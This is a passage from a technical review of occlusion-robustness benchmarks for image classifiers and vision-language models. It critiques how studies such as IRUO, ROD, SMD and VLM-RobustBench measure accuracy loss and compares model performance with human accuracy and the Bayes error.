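Here n is the number of occluder types, k is the number of models, and r̄ is a model's average rank over the occluder types. If the rankings were random for every occluder type, the average ranks would all be close to 7.5 and Q would be about 13. Kassaw and colleagues obtained a Q of 71.0 with up to half the object hidden and 65.5 with more than half hidden. Random rankings would produce values this high less than once in 100 million trials.

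From this they conclude that any of the occluders they tested is suitable for determining how occlusion affects accuracy. The test doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because rejecting random rankings only shows that the occluders agree to some extent. Kendall's W measures how much they agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings:

W = Q / [n(k − 1)]

This gives 71.0 / 78, or about 0.91, at the milder level and 65.5 / 78, or about 0.84, at the heavier one. Both values show strong agreement. But the Friedman test would have rejected random rankings at any Q above about 22.4, which corresponds to a W of only 0.29 and an average correlation of 0.14 between two occluders' rankings.

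W also averages over all 15 pairs of occluder types, and only five of those pairs include real occlusion. The published ranks allow a more direct comparison. This table shows how closely each ranking matches the one for real occluders, with 1 meaning an identical order:

| Ranking compared with real occlusion | Up to half hidden | Over half hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, no occluder | 0.98 | 0.93 |
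| White boxes | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Black boxes | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Noise boxes | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cut-out objects | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Zebra-print boxes | 0.71 | 0.63 |

At the milder level, accuracy on clean pictures predicts the ranking under real occlusion better than any artificial occluder does. At the heavier level, only black boxes predict it better than clean accuracy, and only slightly. A model that is much better in general will usually rank higher with any occluder, so the high W may largely reflect the wide range of clean accuracy among the 14 combinations, from 66.7% to 89.4%.

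The cut-outs look more like real occluders than plain boxes do, but the ranking they produce is less similar to the one produced by real occluders. With only 14 combinations, several of them versions of the same network, this difference could be due to chance. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that more natural-looking artificial occluders are better substitutes for real ones.

### Losses that the rankings hide

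Two occluders can rank models similarly and still cause very different losses. These are the accuracies of four networks, all without extra augmentation in fine-tuning, with up to half the object hidden:

| Network | Clean | Real | Black boxes | Zebra-print boxes | Cut-out objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0.891 | 0.751 | 0.882 | 0.870 | 0.855 |
| DeiT | 0.862 | 0.729 | 0.862 | 0.708 | 0.842 |
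| ViT | 0.800 | 0.659 | 0.367 | 0.363 | 0.376 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.793 | 0.651 | 0.755 | 0.701 | 0.587 |

Under real occlusion, Swin and ViT both lose about 14 points. With black boxes, Swin loses less than 1 point and ViT loses 43. A researcher who used only black boxes would conclude that occlusion hardly affects Swin and that ViT is very fragile. The ranking hides most of this difference, because ViT only drops from eighth place to last.

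ViT's design is an unlikely explanation, because DeiT has nearly the same design and loses nothing with black boxes. The difference may come from the CutMix and random erasing in DeiT's usual training, but this training doesn't protect it from every fill, since it loses 15 points with zebra-print boxes.

When more than half the object is hidden, changing the occluder can reverse even a large difference between two classifiers' scores. Under real occlusion, DeiT with CutMix scores 0.567 and VGG-16 scores 0.430. With zebra-print boxes, VGG-16 scores higher, at 0.401 compared with 0.357 for DeiT with CutMix.

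Every model except ViT is more accurate with black boxes than with real occluders, at both levels of severity. Size and blur probably contribute to this difference, and the distracting appearance of real objects may too. IRUO can't separate these causes. That would require photographs of the same object under the same conditions, with and without a real occluder.

### Photographing each object twice or more

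Lee and colleagues took such photographs for the *Realistic Occlusion Dataset* (ROD), which has a little over 40 objects from 16 classes, including bananas, hammers and laptops. They placed each object on the same table, in front of a plain wall and in soft natural light, and photographed it with a phone on a tripod. They took one clean picture, then 12 more as they moved an occluder from left to right between the camera and the object.

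This arrangement keeps the object's size, pose and background the same, and the occluder affects the light as a real object does. But the occluders were wooden blocks and cardboard squares, painted red or blue, so they had the straight edges that can mislead a network. The amount of the object hidden also changes during the sweep and may be very small when the occluder is near the edge of the frame, so an average over all 12 positions mixes slight and heavy occlusion.

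Lee and colleagues also made the *Superimposed Masked Dataset* (SMD), which pastes cut-out objects onto ImageNet's test photographs. The occluders come from 14 categories, such as drones, popcorn and bacteria, chosen to be outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This avoids penalising a network for correctly naming the occluder, which can happen in IRUO. However, one category, graduation caps, seems to overlap with ImageNet's mortarboard class.

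Patch Mixing, the training method that swaps squares between images, changed accuracy on SMD only slightly at every level of occlusion. Each cell lists the figure for the original network first, then the figure for the network trained with Patch Mixing.

| Network | SMD, 10% hidden | SMD, 20% hidden | SMD, 30% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 63.2% → 64.2% | 41.1% → 42.5% | 38.6% → 40.1% |
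| Swin-T | 68.0% → 68.5% | 51.5% → 52.9% | 49.9% → 50.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 65.1% → 65.4% | 42.8% → 43.2% | 40.4% → 41.6% |
| Swin-S | 71.0% → 71.0% | 55.5% → 55.8% | 54.8% → 53.8% |

Both ConvNeXt networks improved at every level, but by at most 1.5 points. ConvNeXt-T gained 2.2 points on ROD, but that gain could come from a single object. If 40 objects each supply 12 occluded photographs, one object accounts for 2.5 points of accuracy.

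The original small networks also rank differently on the two datasets. Swin-S leads ConvNeXt-S at every level of SMD, by 14 points at the heaviest, but trails it by 4 points in top-five accuracy on ROD. Swin's advantage with pasted objects therefore may not carry over to physical occluders, though ROD has too few objects to provide strong evidence that ConvNeXt-S handles them better.

On SMD, ConvNeXt-T loses 22 points when the hidden share rises from 10% to 20%, but less than 3 points when it rises from 20% to 30%, and the other networks show the same pattern. Lee and colleagues added copies of an occluder until they reached the intended share, and allowed copies to overlap only at the higher levels. These figures therefore don't show the effect of hidden area alone, because the number and arrangement of the occluders change with it.

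### OccludedPASCAL3D+

OccludedPASCAL3D+ pastes cut-outs from COCO onto photographs of 12 kinds of man-made object, such as aeroplanes, sofas and cars. The cut-outs hide 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of the object. These bands are narrower than IRUO's and, unlike SMD's levels, are percentages of the object. *Neural Textured Deformable Meshes for Robust Analysis-by-Synthesis* (2023) uses the original photographs to test both classification and orientation estimation.

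The clean and occluded sets don't match perfectly. *Category-Level Pose Retrieval with Contrastive Features Learnt with Occlusion Augmentation* (2022) reports 10,812 clean test pictures but only 9,983 at the heaviest occlusion level. The number of sofas falls by 19% and the number of cars by only 5%, so the mix of classes changes too. If a classifier labels 90% of the clean pictures correctly, its clean accuracy on the 9,983 that remain could be from about 89% to 97%, depending on how it did on the missing ones. Calculating clean accuracy on only those 9,983 would make the clean and occluded results cover the same pictures.

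*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared pasted objects with black boxes on these photographs. The model's task was to estimate an object's orientation to within 30 degrees, rather than to classify it. It succeeded on 79.8% of the clean pictures, 63.0% of those with 60–80% of the object hidden by pasted objects, and 44.0% of those with a single black rectangle covering 70% of the object's bounding box. The 19-point difference between the two kinds of occluder can't be attributed to their appearance alone, because coverage was measured over the object in one test and over its bounding box in the other.

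### Occlusion tests for vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, so an occlusion test has to allow for what they can work out from the question alone. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models, all with downloadable weights, on 49 kinds of image change. Three of these hide part of the picture with a central block, a randomly placed block or a grid of blocks, each at three levels. The random block hides 5%, 15% or 25% of the area. The central block's settings are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but it is unclear whether they refer to its area or its side. If they refer to its side, the largest block hides only a quarter of the picture.

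Saxena and colleagues used 869 questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on the pictures, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning. They fixed a random seed for each picture so that all the models saw the same blocks in the same places.

They also asked every question without its picture. The difference this makes is the model's visual gain, which they use to put the drop in accuracy on a common scale:

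visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture

relative corruption error = drop in accuracy / visual gain

This measure is similar to retention above chance, but the model's score without a picture replaces chance. It runs from 0%, where the altered picture is as useful as the original, to 100%, where it is no more useful than having no picture. It differs from the relative corruption error that Hendrycks and Dietterich defined, which compares a model with AlexNet.

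For example, Molmo2-4B answers 88.5% of the MMBench questions correctly with the pictures and 44.9% without them, so its visual gain is 43.6 points. The largest central block lowers its accuracy by 9.0 points, which is 21% of that gain (the relative corruption error). Ordinary retention would be 90%, which makes the loss look much milder because it includes the many questions that the model can answer without the pictures.

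Relative corruption error becomes unreliable when a model gains little from the pictures. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B has a visual gain of only 7.1 points, so a 1-point change in accuracy moves its score by 14 percentage points. Its average score over all the image changes is −6.8%, so it did slightly better with damaged pictures than with clean ones. iOcclusion has the same weakness when the clean generalisation gap is small.

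Saxena and colleagues also report the ordinary mean corruption error, using Gemma-3-12B instead of AlexNet as the reference for MMBench. Qwen3-VL-30B scores 64.5% on the three kinds of occlusion, but this mostly reflects its general accuracy, because its error rate on clean pictures is 63% of Gemma's. Comparing the two Molmo2 models is more informative because their clean accuracies are almost equal, at 88.5% and 88.4%. The smaller model's mean corruption error is 85.6% and the larger model's is 81.0%, so the larger model seems to withstand these occluders somewhat better.

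Even with a paired test, researchers can't tell whether a block hides what the question asks about. If a picture shows a red car beside a dog, a block over the dog makes "What animal is this?" unanswerable but barely affects "What colour is the car?". The drop in accuracy therefore depends on the choice of questions as well as on the model. Marking the relevant region for each question would let researchers separate questions whose evidence is hidden from those where it is still visible.

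### What each benchmark controls

| Benchmark | Same picture with and without occlusion? | Confounds it controls | Confounds that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRUO, real occluders | No | Artificial fills and edges; overlap between training and test videos | Size, blur, pose, scene and the class of the occluder |
| IRUO, artificial occluders | Yes, but each version falls into only one severity level | Size, blur, pose and most of the scene | Unfamiliar fills and edges; uneven amounts of occlusion within a level |
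| ROD | Yes, photographed again with an occluder | Size, pose, background and camera | Straight edges; varying amounts of occlusion; very few objects |
| SMD | Yes | Size, pose and scene; occluders that belong to the model's own classes, with one apparent exception | Pasted edges; number and arrangement of occluders |
| OccludedPASCAL3D+ | Mostly, but some pictures are missing at higher levels | Size, pose and scene; share of the object hidden | Pasted edges; a changing mix of classes |
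| VLM-RobustBench | Yes, with the same blocks for every model | Differences in block position between models; questions that need no picture | Artificial fills and edges; whether the block hides the evidence for the answer |

A fixed camera could combine ROD's pairing with IRUO's varied occluders. A camera facing a parked car, for example, would record it both in full view and behind pedestrians, cyclists and vans. Pairing frames taken a few seconds apart would keep the car's size and pose the same and the lighting nearly the same. The test would still need many cars and places, because a thousand frames of one car provide little evidence of how a network handles others.

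## How much of the loss is unavoidable

A well-paired test measures how much accuracy a classifier loses to occlusion, but not how much of that loss a better classifier could have avoided. If a van hides all of a car except one tyre, even the best possible classifier may have to guess. To judge whether a 20-point drop is large, we need to know how much accuracy that classifier would lose on the same pictures.

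### The best possible accuracy

The lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve is called the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give this formula for two classes:

Bayes error = average of min(η, 1 − η)

η is the probability that a picture belongs to the first class, given everything visible in it. The best classifier always chooses the more likely class, so its probability of error is the smaller of η and 1 − η.

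Suppose a box hides the only marking that distinguishes two bird species in half of the test pictures, and 70% of the birds in those pictures belong to the more common species. The best possible classifier names the more common species each time and is wrong on 30% of these pictures. If it makes no mistakes on the other half, the Bayes error is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. A classifier with an error rate of 25% could therefore improve by at most 10 percentage points.

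Nobody knows η for real photographs, so researchers often use people as a stand-in for the best classifier. If people can reliably name an object from what remains visible, the picture must contain enough information. But people may miss evidence that a machine could use. Human accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy, and a model that falls short of it could improve by at least the difference.

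On CIFAR-10, human answers can overestimate the Bayes error. Ushio and colleagues show that, with the ten classes merged into two, an estimate from about 50 human answers per picture is higher than a vision transformer's actual error rate of 0.05%, which the true Bayes error can't exceed. The people labelled pictures already shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the dataset's original labels came from searches for full-sized pictures.

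### People and Swin on the same pictures

Kassaw and colleagues asked 20 people to classify 200 pictures each, which took about an hour. The pictures came from a set of 552 IRUO crops, with eight for each of the 23 classes at each level of occlusion. The crops had either real occluders or none. About seven people saw each picture.

The researchers filtered out blurred pictures and small objects, setting the limits so that the best models labelled about 90% of the unoccluded pictures correctly. This may have removed some pictures that people could label but the models could not.

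Remembering 23 classes is harder for a person than for a network, so people instead answered a series of questions, starting with broad ones such as whether the picture showed an animal. Kassaw and colleagues then removed two people whose accuracy was unusually far below the average for everyone who had seen the same pictures. Removing them is reasonable for estimating the best possible performance, but the result is still an average over individuals. If five of seven people label a picture correctly, it counts as 71% correct, although a majority vote would get it right.

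| | No occlusion | Up to half hidden | Over half hidden | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.947 | 0.862 | 0.800 | 14.7 points |
| Swin with MixUp | 0.940 | 0.837 | 0.772 | 16.8 points |
| DeiT | 0.842 | 0.783 | 0.723 | 11.9 points |
| VGG-16 | 0.755 | 0.674 | 0.554 | 20.1 points |

A model's drop has two parts:

model's drop = people's drop + (gap to people under occlusion − gap to people without it)

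Swin with MixUp lost 14.7 + (2.8 − 0.7) = 16.8 points of accuracy. People lost 14.7 points, seven eighths as much, so most of Swin's drop is not evidence of a weakness specific to the model. VGG-16 lost 5.4 points more than people.

However, the drop in accuracy can be misleading on its own. DeiT lost fewer points than people and kept a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy, but it was less accurate than people at every occlusion level. It was still 7.7 points behind with over half the object hidden.

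Kassaw and colleagues conclude that there is probably only limited room to improve on Swin. The results don't establish this, because the best possible accuracy could be well above 80%. The 2.8-point gap is also uncertain, because it corresponds to about five of the 184 pictures at each level.

One possible human limitation is that people may have known a picture showed a bird but confused the separate classes "bird", "parrot" and "poultry". Merging such classes made little difference to the gap between people and Swin, so this confusion does not explain why the gap was small.

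### Fine and coarse occluders

The gap was larger for occluders with many small openings, such as fences and leaves. Kassaw and colleagues call this property diffuseness and define it as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are not occluding.

For example, two checkerboard patterns can each hide half the picture but differ in diffuseness. When the black squares are single pixels, all four direct neighbours of each black pixel are visible, so the diffuseness is 1. When the squares are 16 pixels wide, only the black pixels along their edges have visible neighbours, and the diffuseness is 1/16.

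In their first experiment, Kassaw and colleagues compared solid grey boxes with grey grids and lines, some at right angles and some oblique. Occlusion ranged from 10% to 90%. At higher levels, people and Swin differed little with solid boxes but much more with grids and lines. The researchers put the difference between the boxes and the finer occluders at about 9 points at the heaviest level.

The second experiment used evenly spaced squares 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide, hiding 25%, 50% or 75% of the picture. Relative to people, Swin was less accurate with squares of 4 pixels or less than with larger squares. With 16-pixel squares, people and Swin were about equally accurate.

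Each experiment used only five new people, who labelled 50 pictures each, 250 in all. If the first experiment divided these evenly among three types of occluder and four levels, each human score rests on about 21 answers, and one answer changes it by almost 5 points. The second experiment had more conditions and so fewer answers for each. The general pattern is therefore more convincing than the size of any one gap.

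Kassaw and colleagues suggest that token size may explain part of the pattern. A checkerboard of single pixels covers half of each of Swin's 4-pixel-wide tokens, while large squares aligned with the tokens leave half of them untouched. Attention maps from a ViT fit this explanation, because attention to the visible parts of the object weakened as the squares became smaller than the ViT's tokens.

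The 4-pixel squares are harder to explain this way, since each could cover exactly one Swin token. Either the squares were misaligned with the tokens, or something else contributed, perhaps the many added edges.

Fine occluders may also destroy less information than a solid box of the same area, as masking scattered pixels did in the retraining experiments. If a model loses as much accuracy on objects behind a fence as on objects behind a box, it may be using the remaining information less well in the fence images. The human comparison therefore has to use the same occluder as the model's test.

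People can find the same visible pixels easier or harder to interpret depending on how the rest of the object is hidden. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* describes earlier findings that people recognise an object much better when something covers parts of it than when the same parts are deleted. A car with no visible front wheel looks less like a car, unless people can see that a bush is hiding the wheel. A grey patch that blends into the background may work more like deletion, which would lower human accuracy and make more of a model's loss look unavoidable.

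### An earlier, more pessimistic comparison

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, found a much larger gap. They used 500 pictures of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes, each with two to four unrelated objects pasted over the vehicle. In 77% of the pictures, the pasted objects hid 60–80% of the vehicle.

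People scored 93.3%. AlexNet scored 50.0%, ResNet-18 54.0% and VGG-16 62.6%, although all three had scored about 90% or more on the clean versions. A model that Zhu and colleagues designed to recognise vehicles from the arrangement of their parts scored 67.0%.

The human score is probably too high for a fair comparison with the networks. The 25 online participants had unlimited time and typed a name for the object inside a red box, without knowing the five classes. Zhu and colleagues excluded 5,359 answers that fitted none of the classes or more than one, leaving 19,341, but the networks had to choose a class for every picture, however unclear. If all the excluded answers counted as errors, human accuracy would be about 73%. That figure would be too low, because people choosing from five options would have got some of those pictures right.

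Zhu and colleagues didn't test people on the clean pictures, so we can't calculate how much accuracy people lost to occlusion.

VGG-16, which was tested in both studies, scored 30.7 points below people in the 2019 test and 24.6 points below them on IRUO's most heavily occluded pictures. The two tests differ in many ways, but IRUO's more optimistic result seems to come largely from including better models.

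### Tests on which models beat people

On some more recent occlusion tests, the best models do better than people. *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 people with 24 models on pictures partly covered by circular masks, and several models were more accurate than the people on these pictures. Most of these models had learned from pictures paired with text, but one had trained on more than 100 million pictures without text.

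The participants saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, which Tousi and colleagues think limited their use of context. IRUO's participants spent about 18 seconds per picture on average. A human score from a brief glimpse is a poor estimate of how much information the picture contains.

The models trained without text often answered "clock" or "bottle", whose features resemble the circular masks. This is the same kind of error as labelling a cat behind a rectangle as a "truck", and people's accuracy under occlusion doesn't suggest that it is unavoidable.

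In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) gave people 2.5 seconds per picture and still found that models did much better. In one of their tests, 150 to 1,000 overlapping shapes hid an estimated 62% to 93% of the object. The best of 19 people labelled 40.4% of the pictures correctly, averaged over five levels of occlusion, while the best model, a large vision transformer called EVA, scored 81.0%.

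Another transformer was fine-tuned on images with the same distortions to measure how much usable information remained. Its accuracy was 89.8% on the images with overlapping shapes, so at most about 10% of answers on them are unavoidably wrong. Treating the best person's accuracy as the limit would have put that figure at about 60%.

Some of that information probably comes from the background. Li and colleagues suggest that models can identify heavily covered objects from their visible surroundings. This counts as legitimate evidence in the Bayes error formula, but it may help little when an object appears somewhere unusual. Measuring how much information remains in the object itself would require removing the background.

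In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) reduced everyday objects to broken outlines and showed them to 50 people for 200 milliseconds. People were still right about half the time with only 35% of the fragments present, while most of the 1,038 models scored barely above chance. GPT-4o, tested separately, came close to human accuracy. Nothing covered the objects, so this was not strictly an occlusion test, but it shows people can beat most models even after a very brief glimpse.

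Among those models, accuracy correlated strongly with the amount of training data (0.81). Architecture mattered much less. Humans did much better than the models on broken outlines, so the necessary information was clearly there. The gap therefore suggests that most of the models had learned too little.

How models compare with humans also depends on the task. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 multimodal models on questions about occlusion in 1,365 constructed images and found that they scored well below a human baseline. Understanding how objects overlap is a different task from naming a partly hidden object, so this result doesn't conflict with models' high scores on classification.

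### Whether models and people find the same occluders hard

Average accuracy can hide avoidable errors. Suppose people label 80% of objects correctly behind bars and 40% behind blobs, while a network scores 40% behind bars and 80% behind blobs. Both average 60%, but together their results show that at least 80% is achievable with either occluder.

Coggan and Tong (2024), in *Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects*, examined such patterns in 30 people and four copies of CORnet-S, a CNN whose recurrent connections let it process information repeatedly. They trained one copy on ordinary ImageNet pictures and the others on pictures with one of three kinds of occluder:

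- computer-generated shapes in a uniform colour
- the outlines of real objects, also in a uniform colour
- real objects with their original textures

The test used greyscale pictures from eight classes. Nine types of occluder, each in black or white, left 10–80% of the object visible. People saw each picture for 100 milliseconds. Coggan and Tong then calculated each network's accuracy for every type and colour of occluder, and correlated these accuracies with each person's.

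All three networks trained with occluders were more accurate than the ordinary one. Training on computer-generated shapes did not make the pattern of accuracy significantly more like people's, but training on natural outlines did, and adding natural textures increased the similarity further. Even the most human-like network accounted for only half of the variation in human results that a model could be expected to explain.

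Coggan and Tong caution against using the accuracies to rank the networks by robustness. Eight of the nine test occluders were computer-generated, and the similarity between training and test occluders strongly predicted accuracy. The measure of human-likeness is also limited, because a network could share people's pattern of difficulty but be less accurate than people with every occluder.

*Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks* (2026) extends the comparison to transformers. Networks trained with geometric shapes as occluders remained vulnerable to natural occluders and were less human-like than those trained with objects cut from photographs. The preprint concludes that common artificial occluders are unsuitable for evaluating robustness to real occlusion. The training result does not support so strong a claim, because tests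 using occluders that work poorly for training could still rank finished models correctly. But the result does suggest that some of the accuracy lost to natural occluders is avoidable, because changing the training images can recover it.
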